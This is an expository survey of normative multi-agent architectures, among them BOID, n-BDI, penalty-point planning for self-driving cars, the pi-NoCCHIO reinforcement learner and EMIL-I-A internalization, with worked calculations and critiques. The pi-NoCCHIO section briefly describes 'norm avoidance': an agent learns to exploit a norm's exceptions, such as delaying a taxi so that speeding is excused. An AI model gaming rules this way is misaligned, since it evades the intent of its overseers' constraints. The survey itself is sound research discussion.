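Dignum, Morley and colleagues discuss a rule of this kind in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*. Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, and he cannot do both. If he decides not to do Bob's task, a norm requires him to tell Bob. Bob's task may be trivial, but Al will look unreliable if he drops it without a word. Al therefore ought to consider this duty before he decides, even though he will have it only if he decides to drop Bob's task.

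Many methods of resolving conflicts search for the smallest set of conflicting items. Here, that set contains only Al's two promises, so a method limited to that set would leave out the duty to tell Bob. Broersen and colleagues conclude that an agent should work out all the effects of each option before choosing.

They therefore let rules share a priority number. When several applicable rules tie for the lowest number, the agent copies its set once for each rule and continues the calculation in every copy. With the two promises tied, Al has two extensions. In one, he does Bob's task and not Chris's. In the other, he does Chris's task, does not do Bob's, and tells Bob. An added component then selects one of these extensions and passes it to the planner. If the planner cannot find a workable plan, it gets the next best extension.

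This gives Al the information he needs but doesn't tell him how to choose. The paper lists several methods, such as picking an extension at random, preferring the one with the most desires, or preferring the one that overlaps most with the others, but it says that all of them have drawbacks and leaves the problem for further research. Unlike architectures that attach penalties to violations, none of these methods takes into account how bad it would be to break a promise.

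Building whole extensions also does not help when the order of priority is so strict that only one extension is possible. Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, gives the example of a BIOD agent that intends to go to a party. If it goes, it wants to drive, and if it drives, it intends not to drink. But if it goes to the party, it is also under an obligation to drink with its friends. The calculation goes as follows:

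1. The agent adds that it will go to the party. Its intention not to drink does not apply, because it has not yet concluded that it will drive.
2. It applies the obligation and adds that it will drink.
3. It applies the desire and adds that it will drive.
4. The intention not to drink now has its condition satisfied, but it contradicts what is already in the set.

The agent therefore drinks and drives, although its type ranks intentions above obligations and desires. Broersen calls the method greedy because the agent always takes the highest-ranked rule that applies at that moment and never looks ahead. He leaves open whether BOID goes wrong here. It does if a high rank is supposed to protect intentions from lower-ranked motives.

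### What the ranking explains

Unlike the robots that could only keep to the right, a BOID agent can represent an obligation and then violate it. It may do so because it believes it cannot fulfill the obligation, has made other plans, has a higher-ranked desire, or has another obligation that conflicts with this one. The hotel example shows that two agents with identical beliefs and motives can differ in whether they comply, just because they rank the motives differently.

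The designer sets an agent's ranking at the start, and BOID does not explain why the agent has it. The ranking is also coarse, because a BOID-type agent puts its most trivial obligation above its strongest desire. Dastani and van der Torre acknowledge that many applications need a finer ranking, since an agent may rank some obligations above some desires and other desires above other obligations. They divide each component into smaller ones and rank those. But as the designer divides the components further, the ranking becomes more like a list of decisions about individual cases, and calling the agent social or selfish means less.

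The obligations also come from outside the theory. In the 1998 account of norm acceptance, an agent checks whether a norm is genuine and adopts it only if obeying would serve one of its goals. The 2001 paper describes no such checks. Once a rule is in the obligation component, it can produce a goal without serving any other goal. Obligations in BOID therefore don't each need a further aim to justify them, but only because the designer has already decided how much obligations matter.

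A social agent with an obligation to stop at red lights, and no conflicting intention, will stop whether or not there is a camera, because its rules do not mention cameras. But like the keep-right robots, it never depended on enforcement, so it has not made the change that would count as internalizing the norm.

One could try to represent that change by moving the rule from obligations to desires, as a later proposal does. A selfish agent would then stop even if it had an obligation to hurry. But the 2001 paper describes no process that turns an obligation into a desire. Its control loop updates all four components at the end of each round, but the paper specifies only how to update the intentions. The extension that the agent selects supplies its prior intentions for the next round.

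This lets an obligation gain some force. Suppose that on Monday a BIDO agent has an obligation to visit its mother-in-law on Saturday and no desire to do anything else that day. The visit enters the extension and becomes an intention. If on Friday the agent starts wanting to spend Saturday at the beach, it will still make the visit, because it ranks intentions above desires. If it had already had that desire on Monday, it would have gone to the beach. So a selfish agent may keep an obligation because it came up before any competing desire. The agent has committed itself only to this visit, so it has not internalized the obligation. Next month's visit will again start out as an obligation that any competing desire can override.

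### Later versions of BOID

Most of the early follow-up work made BOID easier to build. *Programming BOID-plan agents deliberating about conflicts among defeasible mental attitudes and plans* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2004) presents a programming language for agents that generate goals from their desires, obligations and intentions, select among them, and then make and carry out plans.

The 2005 paper treats each component as a device with inputs and outputs. Designers can change the inside of a component without affecting the rest of the agent, as long as the same inputs give the same outputs. The components can also follow different logics. It makes sense for an agent's beliefs to include whatever it has observed, but its desires should not include whatever it believes. Someone who wants to go to the dentist may believe that it will hurt without wanting it to hurt.

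That paper also defines realism without relying on a particular order of calculation. Roughly, desires may add to what an agent concludes, but they must not displace beliefs it would have had without them. For example, an agent that would otherwise believe its car will be sold must still believe this when it wants to keep the car. This is a better account of wishful thinking, but it does not provide a way for a rule to move from one component to another.

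In his 2020 talk, Broersen returned to the question of where an agent's values come from. He said that BOID's moral source was its obligation rules, but added that "the real moral source is the programmer who provided them". A rule such as "you need to help your neighbor" is too specific to serve as a moral source, because a programmer would have to write a similar rule for every situation. An agent could learn its rules from examples instead, but Broersen thinks this leads to moral relativism. He suggested adding a component for general principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance, but did not work out how it would function. Someone would still have to choose the principles, though the agent might be able to apply them to cases its programmer had not foreseen.

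Two years later, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) developed *BOID\**, a version that represents the purposes behind obligations. In their main example, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and sees a drowning child on the way. The original BOID gives the right answer if the designer ranks the obligation to help above the obligation to meet the friend, but nothing in the agent represents why helping is more important.

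BOID* adds rules that lead from a purpose to an action, such as "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break promises, meet the friend". The agent follows each chain of rules from an ultimate purpose to something it can do. In this case, it ranks saving lives above keeping promises, so it chooses the chain that leads to helping the child. It then forms an intention to help and gives its earlier intention to have lunch the lowest priority.

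The new rules also prevent a kind of wishful thinking that putting beliefs first does not. Suppose an agent wants decaf coffee and believes it can have decaf only if some is available. If the designer writes this belief as "if I have decaf, decaf is available", the rule does not apply until the agent has added its desire to the set. The agent then concludes that decaf is available just because it wants some. In BOID*, desires and obligations do not directly affect what the agent believes, and the agent forms only a conditional intention to have decaf if it is available.

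BOID* better explains why an agent complies. An agent that helps in order to save a life has a reason to help beyond the bare obligation. If the designer encodes saving lives as a desire, the agent resembles the clean-air program from the 1998 theory, which kept its emissions low for a purpose of its own. In the published example, though, saving lives is itself an obligation, and the agent has no further reason for it.

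The designer still supplies the ranking. Pandžić and colleagues stipulate that saving lives comes before keeping promises, and they assume throughout that desires rank below obligations and intentions. They plan to replace these priorities with explicit rules about when one kind of motive is more important than another. Deliberation in BOID* can add and remove intentions and lower the priority of overridden ones, but it doesn't change the lists of obligations and desires. An agent that repeatedly rescues children will therefore not come to want to rescue them unless its designer gives it that desire.

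Recent designs outside the BOID family also build in how an agent resolves conflicts. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares five architectures for search-and-rescue agents that a user has told to rescue a particular victim. One makes the agent follow the assignment without considering norms, and another makes it follow the assignment within constraints such as a ban on entering hazardous areas. Designers can change how an agent responds to the same conflict by choosing a different architecture.

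The BOID* researchers have also started to study behavior that does not come from deliberation. In their 2022 paper, they propose systems that detect when a person's habits conflict with what the person has decided to do. Utrecht University's *Empowering Human Intentions* lists a current project on "goals and habits in BOID-h".

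## Compliance by weighing: penalties, uncertainty and deliberate violation

A BOID agent breaks an obligation whenever its fixed ranking puts a conflicting motive first. In 1999 Castelfranchi, Dignum, Jonker and Treur proposed deliberative normative agents, which can adopt a norm and still decide to break it in a particular case. They argued that an agent with fixed protocols cannot respond to unpredicted changes.

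*Social Power and Norms* (Lopez y Lopez, 2003) gives the example of a robot lawnmower with a norm of keeping away from lakes, which protects it from damage. If the mower can avoid hitting a child only by veering toward a lake, it should break the norm that time and go on avoiding lakes afterwards.

Criado, Argente and colleagues write in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments* that the 1999 proposal offered sound intuitions but did not specify how an agent should make such decisions. Later designs do specify this.

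### Comparing the goals at stake

López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, represent a norm as a record that lists the goals it prescribes, who must achieve them, who benefits, when the norm applies, any exceptions, and the rewards and penalties. The rewards and penalties are themselves goals that other agents must achieve. For example, students must pay for their university accommodation, and a second norm prescribes what hall managers must do when a student refuses. The managers also decide which norms to follow, so they could leave the student unpunished. The decision procedure in López y López's thesis assumes instead that every penalty and reward is carried out.

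Before deciding, the agent works out three sets of goals:

- *N*, its goals that fulfilling the norm would hinder
- *P*, its goals that the penalty would hinder
- *B*, its goals that the reward would help to achieve

The importance of each set depends on the agent's current motivations. When a norm conflicts with its goals, an agent with the "pressured" strategy fulfills the norm only if *P* is more important than *N*. For example, someone who would rather spend her tax money on a holiday abroad will pay her taxes if the fine would prevent her from having something she values more than the holiday. If *N* is empty, the pressured agent complies only if *P* is not empty. The "opportunistic" strategy works the same way, with *B* in place of *P*.

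Penalties and rewards therefore matter only if they affect something the agent wants. Being excluded from fashionable society will not change how someone dresses if she does not want to belong to it, and a boy who hates spinach will not clean his room for a spinach pie.

Lopez y Lopez defines nine strategies in all:

| Strategy | The agent complies if |
|---|---|
| Social | The norm applies |
| Rebellious | Never |
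| Fearful | The norm carries a penalty, even a harmless one |
| Greedy | The norm carries a reward, even a useless one |
| Pressured | The penalty would hinder its goals, and more important ones than the norm would |
| Opportunistic | The reward would help its goals, and more important ones than the norm would hinder |
| Simple imitation | Another agent has complied |
| Reasoned imitation | It has seen others rewarded for complying and penalized for violating |
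| Reciprocation | The agents who would benefit have kept norms that benefited it |

A designer can combine these strategies, for example by making an agent social about norms that do not conflict with its goals and rebellious about those that do. A "selfish" agent is supposed to comply if either the penalty or the reward gives it enough reason to. However, the formulas in the thesis join the two conditions with "and", so they do not cover a norm that has an effective penalty and no reward. Replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions for complying fixes this, but the agent still does not add the penalty and the reward together. If each is slightly less important than the holiday, it goes on holiday, even if the two together would outweigh it.

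The simple imitation rule has a similar gap. Under this rule, an agent complies with the norm if someone has complied and violates it if someone has violated it, but in most groups both will be true. Lopez y Lopez suggests following the majority as a refinement.

Once the agent has decided, it updates its goals. With *G* for its current goals and *Q* for the goals prescribed by the norms it will fulfill:

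new goals = (*G* ∪ *Q*) \ (*N* ∪ *B* ∪ *P*)

Here *N* and *B* come from the norms the agent will fulfill, and *P* from those it has rejected. The agent adopts what the norms it will fulfill require and gives up whatever this makes impossible. It also drops goals that the rewards will achieve for it or that it expects the penalties to ruin. For example, an agent that decides not to pay its taxes plans for the fine from the start.

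### n-BDI: norms, beliefs and desires with degrees

Criado and colleagues designed the n-BDI architecture for agents that are unsure of their situation. In their example, a norm requires a firefighter in a burning building to abort a rescue when it becomes too risky. The firefighter cannot tell exactly how risky the rescue is, or what will happen as a result of leaving or staying.

Beliefs, desires and intentions in n-BDI therefore have degrees between 0 and 1. If the firefighter believes to degree 0.5 that the building is risky, it considers this 50% likely. A desire of degree 1 has the maximum strength.

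The agent stores its attitudes in separate "contexts", each with its own logic. Three contexts hold its beliefs, desires and intentions. The norm acquisition context holds the norms in force, and the norm relevance context holds the instances of those norms that apply to particular agents in the present situation. Bridge rules connect the contexts by adding a new formula to one when certain formulas appear in one or more others.

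A decision about the rescue norm goes as follows:

1. **Salience.** Three experts, who might be the firefighter's instructor, station boss and brigade leader, tell it that the norm exists and rate its salience at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. One bridge rule copies these opinions from the beliefs into the norm acquisition context, and another combines them. The agent gives each opinion a weight that depends on how close it is to the others. The weights are 0.7, 0.425 and 0.675, and the weighted average is 0.64. A plain average would be 0.58, because the outlier would count as much as the other two.

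2. **Relevance.** The next bridge rule multiplies the norm's salience by the agent's certainty that the norm's condition holds and its certainty that it has the role the norm addresses. The firefighter is 50% sure that the rescue is risky and fully sure that it is a firefighter, so the relevance is 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.

3. **Willingness.** The agent then compares the consequences of obeying and violating the norm. For each consequence, *p* is its probability and *d* is how much the agent wants it, from −1 to 1:

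   willingness = (Σ*pd* / Σ*p* if it obeys) − (Σ*pd* / Σ*p* if it violates)

If the firefighter obeys the norm, it will certainly abort the rescue, which it neither wants nor minds in itself, and it has a 50% chance of surviving, which it wants to degree 1. The average of these desires, weighted by probability, is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. If it violates the norm, it will certainly stay, and it has a 25% chance of saving another victim, which it also wants to degree 1, so the average is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20. Its willingness to obey is the difference between the two averages, 0.13.

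4. **A new desire.** The designer has set a threshold of 0.05. Because 0.13 is higher, the last bridge rule adds a desire to abort the rescue, with a strength of 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04.

The agent has a plan for leaving the building, so it drops its intention to continue the rescue and leaves. The example does not explain how a desire of 0.04 can displace an intention of degree 1.

The norm's salience affects the strength of the new desire, but the agent decides whether to form that desire by comparing only its willingness with the threshold. If the firefighter were unwilling, even a salience of 1 would not give it a desire to obey.

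Using averages also means that an extra reward for obeying can make an agent disobey. Suppose the fire department offers a small bonus for obeying and leaving the burning building. The firefighter is sure to get the bonus and wants it to degree 0.1. The average for obeying falls from 0.33 to 0.6 / 2.5 = 0.24, because the firefighter wants the bonus less than survival. Willingness drops to 0.04, below the threshold, so the firefighter stays in the building. A design that added up the benefits would not have this problem.

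### Testing the firefighters

Criado and colleagues tested n-BDI on simulated grids between 3 and 10 cells wide, running 1,000 simulations for each combination of grid size, door size and number of victims. A new fire broke out in a free cell every round. One firefighter ignored the norm, and another left whenever the share of burning cells around it passed a fixed limit. The researchers set this limit to 0.31 and the n-BDI threshold to 0.08, the values that gave the best results in earlier runs.

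The n-BDI firefighter can have one of three personalities. The empathetic one values its life and the victims' lives equally. The coward wants to save victims only half as much as it wants to survive, and the brave one has the opposite preference. In the worked example above, the coward's willingness to leave would be 0.23 and the brave firefighter's would be −0.03, so the brave one would stay.

| Firefighter | Victims saved | Firefighter survives | Success |
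|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Fixed risk limit | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| Empathetic n-BDI | 87.83% | 76.80% | 66.76% |
| Coward n-BDI | 84.22% | 79.80% | 66.17% |
| Brave n-BDI | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

Success is the product of the other two columns. The first firefighter saves almost 100% of victims by construction, because the researchers used its average performance to estimate how many victims anyone could save.

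The empathetic firefighter beats the one with a fixed limit by less than four percentage points. Criado and colleagues attribute the small margin to having only one firefighter in each simulation. They take the result as evidence that flexible reasoning about norms helps agents adapt. I am not convinced, because the n-BDI firefighter also has more information. It estimates its chances from its distance to the door and to nearby victims, while the fixed-limit firefighter looks only at the neighboring flames. A fixed rule that used the same distances might do just as well. The experiment also kept the norm's salience at 0.64, so it did not test how the agent learns about norms.

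### Choosing between plans: NoA and Nu-BDI

The agents described so far apply norms when deciding whether to take on a goal, while NoA and Nu-BDI apply them to plans. This matters when an agent can reach a goal in more than one way. For example, a courier may be able to deliver a parcel by driving through a pedestrian zone or by going around it. Delivering the parcel does not conflict with the ban on driving in the zone, but the route through the zone does.

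A NoA agent starts with norms that its designer has written, each with conditions for when it takes effect and when it expires. Accounts differ on what the agent does with a forbidden action. Yan and colleagues describe it as filtering such actions out, and Criado and colleagues class NoA among the architectures whose agents always observe their norms, even at the expense of their goals. In other accounts, NoA only labels an option as inconsistent with a norm and leaves the choice to the agent. The courier cannot consider the route through the zone if NoA filters, but if NoA only labels, the courier can knowingly take the forbidden route, which would make it a deliberative normative agent in the 1999 sense.

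*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) groups Nu-BDI (Meneguzzi et al., 2015) with designs in which the agent chooses among existing plans by their utility, taking penalties or rewards into account. Such an agent can violate a norm if the plan with the highest utility does, but it cannot find a compliant plan that it doesn't already have.

### Penalty points for a self-driving car

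Tummala and Inclezan's framework counts a plan's penalties while building it. A designer writes the rules in a policy language and gives each one a number of penalty points. A program translates them into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver searches for the best solution that satisfies a set of rules. At each step of a plan, the agent incurs points if it does something forbidden or fails to do something obligatory. An action that breaks two rules incurs the points for both.

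The main example is a self-driving car in a small town. The penalty is 3 points for entering a "Do not enter" road and 2 for rolling through a stop sign. On slower roads, speeding carries a penalty of 1 to 3 points depending on the excess, reaching 3 at 20 mph over the limit.

The person in charge of the car sets it to one of two modes. In emergency mode, it minimizes travel time and uses penalty points only to break ties. In non-emergency mode, it minimizes points first and then time. On one trip, the two modes produce these plans:

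- *Emergency:* The car enters a forbidden road and speeds on all four stretches of the route, at one point driving at 85 mph where the limit is 25. The plan takes 30 units of time and costs 15 points.
- *Non-emergency:* The car takes a longer route and waits for a stopped school bus. The plan takes 67 units of time and costs no points.

Both modes put time and points in a fixed order of priority instead of weighing one against the other. A car in emergency mode would accept any number of points to save one unit of time, and in the other mode it would accept any delay to avoid one point. BOID also uses a fixed order, but it ranks kinds of motive rather than two totals. Tummala and Inclezan also suggest a mode that looks for the plan with the fewest points within a time limit, which seems closer to what a careful driver in a hurry would do.

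Speeding points are also capped, so once the car is 20 mph over the limit, going faster adds no points. By the paper's own timing rule, it could drive at 85 mph on every stretch of the emergency route, finish in 20 time units and incur no more points. Either the model restricts speeds in a way the paper does not mention, or the printed plan is not the fastest.

Tummala and Inclezan give a very high penalty, such as 50 points, to driving through a pedestrian crossing in use or past a stopped school bus, and then exclude every plan that incurs it. Like the keep-right robots, the car therefore cannot choose to break these two rules, whatever it would gain. If every available plan would harm someone, the designer can replace the exclusion with an instruction to minimize such violations.

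The tests compare the framework with an earlier one whose "risky" agents ignore the rules and look for the plan with the fewest steps. In six of thirteen traffic scenarios, the risky agent finds a shorter plan than the new framework's agent does in emergency mode, because it does not stop for people. In one of these scenarios, pedestrians are crossing at an intersection, and the risky agent drives straight through while the new agent stops. The new agent still approaches the intersection at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit, because the rule that protects pedestrians only requires it to stop when it gets there.

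The new framework was slower than the old one in the traffic tests, taking roughly 4 to 5 seconds per plan with six speeds to choose from and 13 to 19 seconds with eleven. A later improvement cut this to 6 seconds or less. In a second test domain, where an agent moves through rooms with locked doors and fires, the new framework was much faster than the old one. These tests show that the method can find plans in small settings, but not whether the penalties are right. Tummala and Inclezan say that experts in ethics and traffic regulation should set the real ones.

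### Learning to avoid violations

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* argues against combining penalties and rewards into a single score. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If a violation only subtracts a penalty from that reward, a large enough reward can always make the violation worthwhile.

The thesis develops an agent called π-NoCCHIO, which keeps running estimates of the total reward and the number of violations it can expect from each action in each situation. When it acts, it considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

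For example, an autonomous taxi sees a customer beside a city road. There is a parking lot nearby, and the speed limit is 50 km/h. The taxi has learned these estimates:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking lot at 50 km/h. If each violation instead deducted a fixed number of points from the reward, the taxi would stop on the road whenever the deduction was below 40.

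During training, a "judge" tells the taxi when it has committed a violation. The judge contains models of several stakeholders, here the taxi company and the police, and it works as follows:

1. It turns the situation into simple facts, such as that the vehicle is a taxi and has stopped on the road.
2. Each stakeholder model uses these facts to produce arguments about whether a norm applies. The company argues that taxis may make short stops on the road. The police reply that this exception does not hold when there is parking nearby.
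3. The judge works out which arguments survive the attacks of the others. The police's argument defeats the company's, so the ban on stopping stands.
4. The taxi has broken a norm that applies, so the judge sends it a violation signal of −1. Otherwise the signal would be 0.

π-NoCCHIO therefore looks closely at whether a norm applies in each case, but unlike Lopez y Lopez's agents it never asks whether complying is worth the cost. It commits a violation only when all its options carry the same risk of one or a greater risk. In the basic version every violation counts equally, so it would break one serious norm to avoid breaking two trivial ones, although a designer can give the norms different weights.

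The thesis evaluates two variants in simulated taxi environments, tracking reward and violations during training. It also identifies a problem it calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to exploit the exceptions to a norm. For instance, if being late excused speeding, a taxi might learn to delay until it was late enough to speed without the judge recording a violation.

### What happens when the penalty goes away

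If an authority stops penalizing violations of a norm, a pressured agent no longer has any reason to comply. Under Lopez y Lopez's rule, it rejects the norm even if complying has no downside for it. The driver who stops only for the camera behaves this way, and so does a fearful agent.

Criado and colleagues object that agents in Lopez y Lopez's approach have no motive to comply without enforcement. That is true of the strategies based on penalties and rewards, but not of all nine strategies. A social agent complies anyway, though only because its designer made it do so. An agent that reciprocates complies as long as the others do their part. An agent that simply imitates others can also comply without penalties, but if the agents it copies were complying out of fear, they will stop without enforcement, and so will the imitator.

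The n-BDI firefighter leaves the building because it wants to survive, even though its norm has no penalty. It resembles the clean-air program in this respect. The norm prompts the firefighter to consider leaving, but the calculation of its willingness gives no weight to the fact that a norm requires it. Criado Pacheco's *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems* gives a fuller account of n-BDI, in which willingness depends on interest, expectation and emotion. The emotional component could in principle lead an agent to comply even if it expects no penalty for violation and no benefit from compliance.

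In the 2025 framework, the penalty points are part of the car's own planning. The car counts them whether or not police are around, so it would keep complying if the town stopped issuing fines. But if the designer deleted the points for a rule, the car would break that rule whenever doing so saved time.

π-NoCCHIO can do without its judge after training. The designer can remove the stakeholder models, and the taxi will still avoid the actions that it has learned to associate with violations. But this depends on the training having stopped. If the taxi kept learning without the judge and sometimes tried a forbidden action, it would receive no violation signal, and its estimate for that action would move back toward zero.

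## Internalization: how EMIL-I-A stops calculating

EMIL-I-A, short for "EMIL Internalizer Agent", is designed so that it can keep complying after it stops expecting punishment. At first it weighs the costs and benefits of complying, much as a pressured agent does. Under certain conditions, it stops weighing them and simply complies.

### Complying as an end in itself

Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì (2010), in *Internalizing Norms*, described internalization as a mental process that takes in norms and produces new goals, but they left building such an agent to later work. Andrighetto and colleagues built one the same year and added that the new goals must be terminal, meaning that the agent pursues them for their own sake. For example, a driver who used to stop at red lights because of the camera has internalized the norm once her goal of stopping depends only on her belief that the norm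 exists.

EMIL-I-A's designers distinguish three depths of internalization:

- *A normative goal free of enforcement.* The agent complies because the norm exists. Any enforcement now comes from the agent itself, through guilt or loss of self-esteem when it violates the norm and pride when it complies.
- *An ordinary personal goal.* Someone stops eating meat for ethical reasons and, over time, comes to dislike the taste. She may still believe that eating meat is wrong, but that is no longer why she avoids it.
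- *An automatic response.* A driver sees a red light and her foot moves to the brake. She makes no decision and could hardly describe the movements involved.

Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, uses "internalization" to mean this automatic response. He describes it as learning not to think about norms, such as getting dressed in the morning without considering being a nudist for the day. Andrighetto and colleagues object that this leaves out how people regain control. For example, a driver who has stopped at a red light without thinking can still drive on when a police officer waves her through.

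The word "depth" suggests that a norm becomes more fully the agent's own at each stage, but the agent also acts less and less because of the norm. Only an agent with a normative goal complies for that reason. The vegetarian would leave meat on her plate even if she became convinced that there was nothing wrong with eating it.

In the 1998 theory, by contrast, an internalized norm still serves a further goal. The clean-air program kept emissions low only as a means to another goal.

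The personal goal is closer to the 1998 definition, since the vegetarian avoids meat to avoid a taste she dislikes. The same is true of the ex-smoker who stays off cigarettes because food tastes good again. Andrighetto and colleagues treat her discovery that food tastes good again as one of five factors that can lead an agent to internalize a norm. The 1998 definition of internalization had thus become one of its possible causes by 2010. The example fits the new definition awkwardly, because that definition requires a terminal goal and she avoids cigarettes to enjoy her food.

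The other four factors are these:

- *Consistency:* The norm fits with what the agent already believes, wants and has internalized. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that antismoking campaigns work better when they build on existing norms about healthy living than when they warn of death, because young people give little weight to distant consequences.
- *Urgency:* The norm answers a problem that often comes up when there is little time to think.
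- *Saved calculation:* The agent keeps reaching the same decision, so it can save effort by not making it again.
- *Salience:* The norm seems active and important in the agent's group.

EMIL-I-A implements only saved calculation and salience. According to its designers, it models only the first depth, the normative goal free of enforcement.

### What an automatic response skips

An agent that responds automatically skips the steps of the 1998 theory, from recognizing a norm to deciding whether to comply. Castelfranchi later added detail to these steps. Before forming a normative goal, the agent works out what the norm requires in its situation. Before deciding, it considers its possible motives for obeying or disobeying. If it decides to obey, it forms an intention and acts on it, though it may still violate the norm by accident.

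A driver who went through all of this at every red light would waste her time, because the same situation requires the same action each time. A routine links the stimulus directly to the behavior. Castelfranchi calls this a "shortcut" and assumes that the longer process usually came first and still justifies the routine. He allows that the routine can also come first, when someone learns to stop at red by imitation and understands only later that there is a rule.

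Some norms are poorly suited to routines. Castelfranchi's examples include paying taxes, which takes some conscious thought about what one owes and why. But where a routine is possible, he says, social order requires only that people act as if they had the norm in mind.

If a routine gets its justification from the deliberation it replaced, it matters which motive decided that deliberation. Two drivers may brake by the same reflex, one after years of respecting the traffic law and the other after years of fearing fines.

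### How the agent estimates salience

EMIL-I-A keeps a running estimate of each norm's salience, from 0 to 1. In the 2015 version, the estimate starts at 0.5 when the agent recognizes the norm. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, give the formula for updating it:

Salₜ = Salₜ₋₁ + (1 / (α × φ)) × (*w*C + O × *w*O + NPD × *w*NPD + P × *w*P + S × *w*S + E × *w*E)

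Here α is the number of neighbors the agent has, and φ is a scaling value that helps keep salience between 0 and 1. The letters O, NPD, P, S and E stand for how often the agent has registered each cue, and each *w* is the weight of a cue:

| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent's own behavior (C) | +0.99 if it complies, −0.99 if it violates |
| A neighbor complies (O) | +0.33 |
| A neighbor violates and nobody punishes it (NPD) | −0.66 |
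| The agent sees, imposes or receives a punishment (P) | +0.33 |
| The agent sees, imposes or receives a sanction (S) | +0.99 |
| The agent hears someone state the norm (E) | +0.99 |

In the EMIL work, punishments and sanctions both impose a cost, but only sanctions include a message that a norm was broken. A sanction therefore raises the norm's salience three times as much as a punishment.

Suppose an agent in a file-sharing network has ten neighbors, and the norm is to share a file when asked. In one round, the agent shares a file. Seven of its neighbors also share, and three refuse. One of the three gets away with it, one receives a punishment and one receives a sanction. Another neighbor reminds everyone that they should share. The weighted cues add up as follows:

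0.99 + (7 × 0.33) − 0.66 + 0.33 + 0.99 + 0.99 = 4.95

If φ is 5, salience rises by 4.95 / (10 × 5) = 0.099, from 0.5 to about 0.6. If every round goes the same way, salience reaches its maximum of 1 in the sixth round.

Now suppose that nobody punishes or sanctions violations or mentions the norm, but the same seven neighbors keep sharing. The total is 0.99 + 2.31 − 1.98 = 1.32, so salience still rises, though it takes 19 rounds to reach 1. Widespread compliance can therefore make a norm salient without any enforcement. Leaving aside the agent's own behavior, this happens when more than two thirds of its neighbors comply, because one unpunished violation cancels out two cases of compliance.

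The agent's own behavior can determine whether salience rises or falls. If it refuses to share in the second case, the total becomes −0.99 + 2.31 − 1.98 = −0.66 and salience falls. This is a strange way to estimate how important a norm is to a group, because an agent that shares only to avoid punishment counts its own sharing as evidence that the norm matters, and gives it three times the weight of a neighbor's.

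These examples treat the cues as counts, following Villatoro and colleagues, but the 2015 version describes them as fractions of the possible total. With fractions, an agent that complied in every round could never lose a norm, because the total would be positive (0.99 − 0.66 = 0.33) even if all its neighbors violated the norm unpunished. Agents in the 2015 simulations do lose norms, so counts seem the better reading.

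### Are the weights right?

Andrighetto and colleagues say they "interpreted" EMIL-I-A's weights from a 1990 study of littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and two colleagues. They reasoned that cues closely related to normative motives should count for more than cues that might come from self-interest.

An experiment with people gives some support to the large difference between sanctions and punishments. In *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013), groups of four played thirty rounds of a game in which each player could contribute up to 20 tokens to a common pool. The group gained from contributions, but each player did better by keeping the tokens. In rounds 11 to 20, players in some groups could punish others, paying 1 token for every 3 taken from the target. Players in other groups could send messages saying how much one should contribute and why, and those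 in a third set could do both. In the last ten rounds, nobody could do either.

| What players could do in rounds 11–20 | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Send messages | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Players who could do both contributed the most and rarely needed to punish. Those who could only punish did so more than five times as often.

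The last column shows what people did once enforcement had stopped, which makes it the closest thing in this work to a human test of internalization. Groups that had used both methods contributed much more than the others, but their contributions fell from 14.46 to 9.08, only slightly above where they had started, so most of the increase disappeared with the sanctions. The return to the starting level may still reflect some lasting effect, because contributions had been falling in all the groups before round 11.

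The researchers also simulated the game with agents that track salience, and the agents' behavior followed similar trends. This supports the general idea that messages about a norm add to the effect of punishment, but it does not confirm the six weights individually. It also does not test internalization, because the simulated agents never stop taking their own payoffs into account.

Villatoro and colleagues found a similar advantage for sanctions in a simulation without human players. Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Sanctions produced cooperation even when the fine was just large enough to make defection unprofitable, while punishments needed a larger fine. With the fine fixed at 5, enforcement cost the population 24.4 units per time step using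 punishments and 7.9 using sanctions. The paper calls this a 32% reduction, but by its own figures the reduction is about two thirds.

These agents are designed to respond to salience, so the simulation shows what would follow if people also responded to it. The experiment with people is better evidence that they do.

### Two conditions for internalizing

The 2015 version of EMIL-I-A internalizes a norm when two conditions hold:

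1. The norm's salience is 1.
2. The agent's cost-benefit calculation has given the same decision at least ten times in a row. A different decision resets the count.

The agent in the first file-sharing example reaches a salience of 1 in round six. If it decides to share in every round, it completes its ten consecutive decisions in round ten and internalizes the norm. If it refuses once in round seven because the risk of punishment seems low, it internalizes the norm no earlier than round 17.

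From then on, the agent shares without calculating whether it should. It continues to track the norm's salience, and if the norm loses salience in the group, the agent can go back to calculating. It can internalize only one norm for each situation. For example, if people in different groups greet each other by waving, shaking hands or kissing, an agent can make only one of these automatic.

The 2010 version had looser conditions for internalization. Salience and the number of calculations each had to pass some threshold, so an agent could internalize a norm before its salience reached the maximum. The technical statement of the rule also did not require the calculations to have the same result, although Andrighetto and colleagues mention that requirement elsewhere. The 2010 version was stricter in one respect, because a punishment or message affected salience only if it involved a "consistent"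 agent, meaning one that had itself cooperated before punishing a defector.

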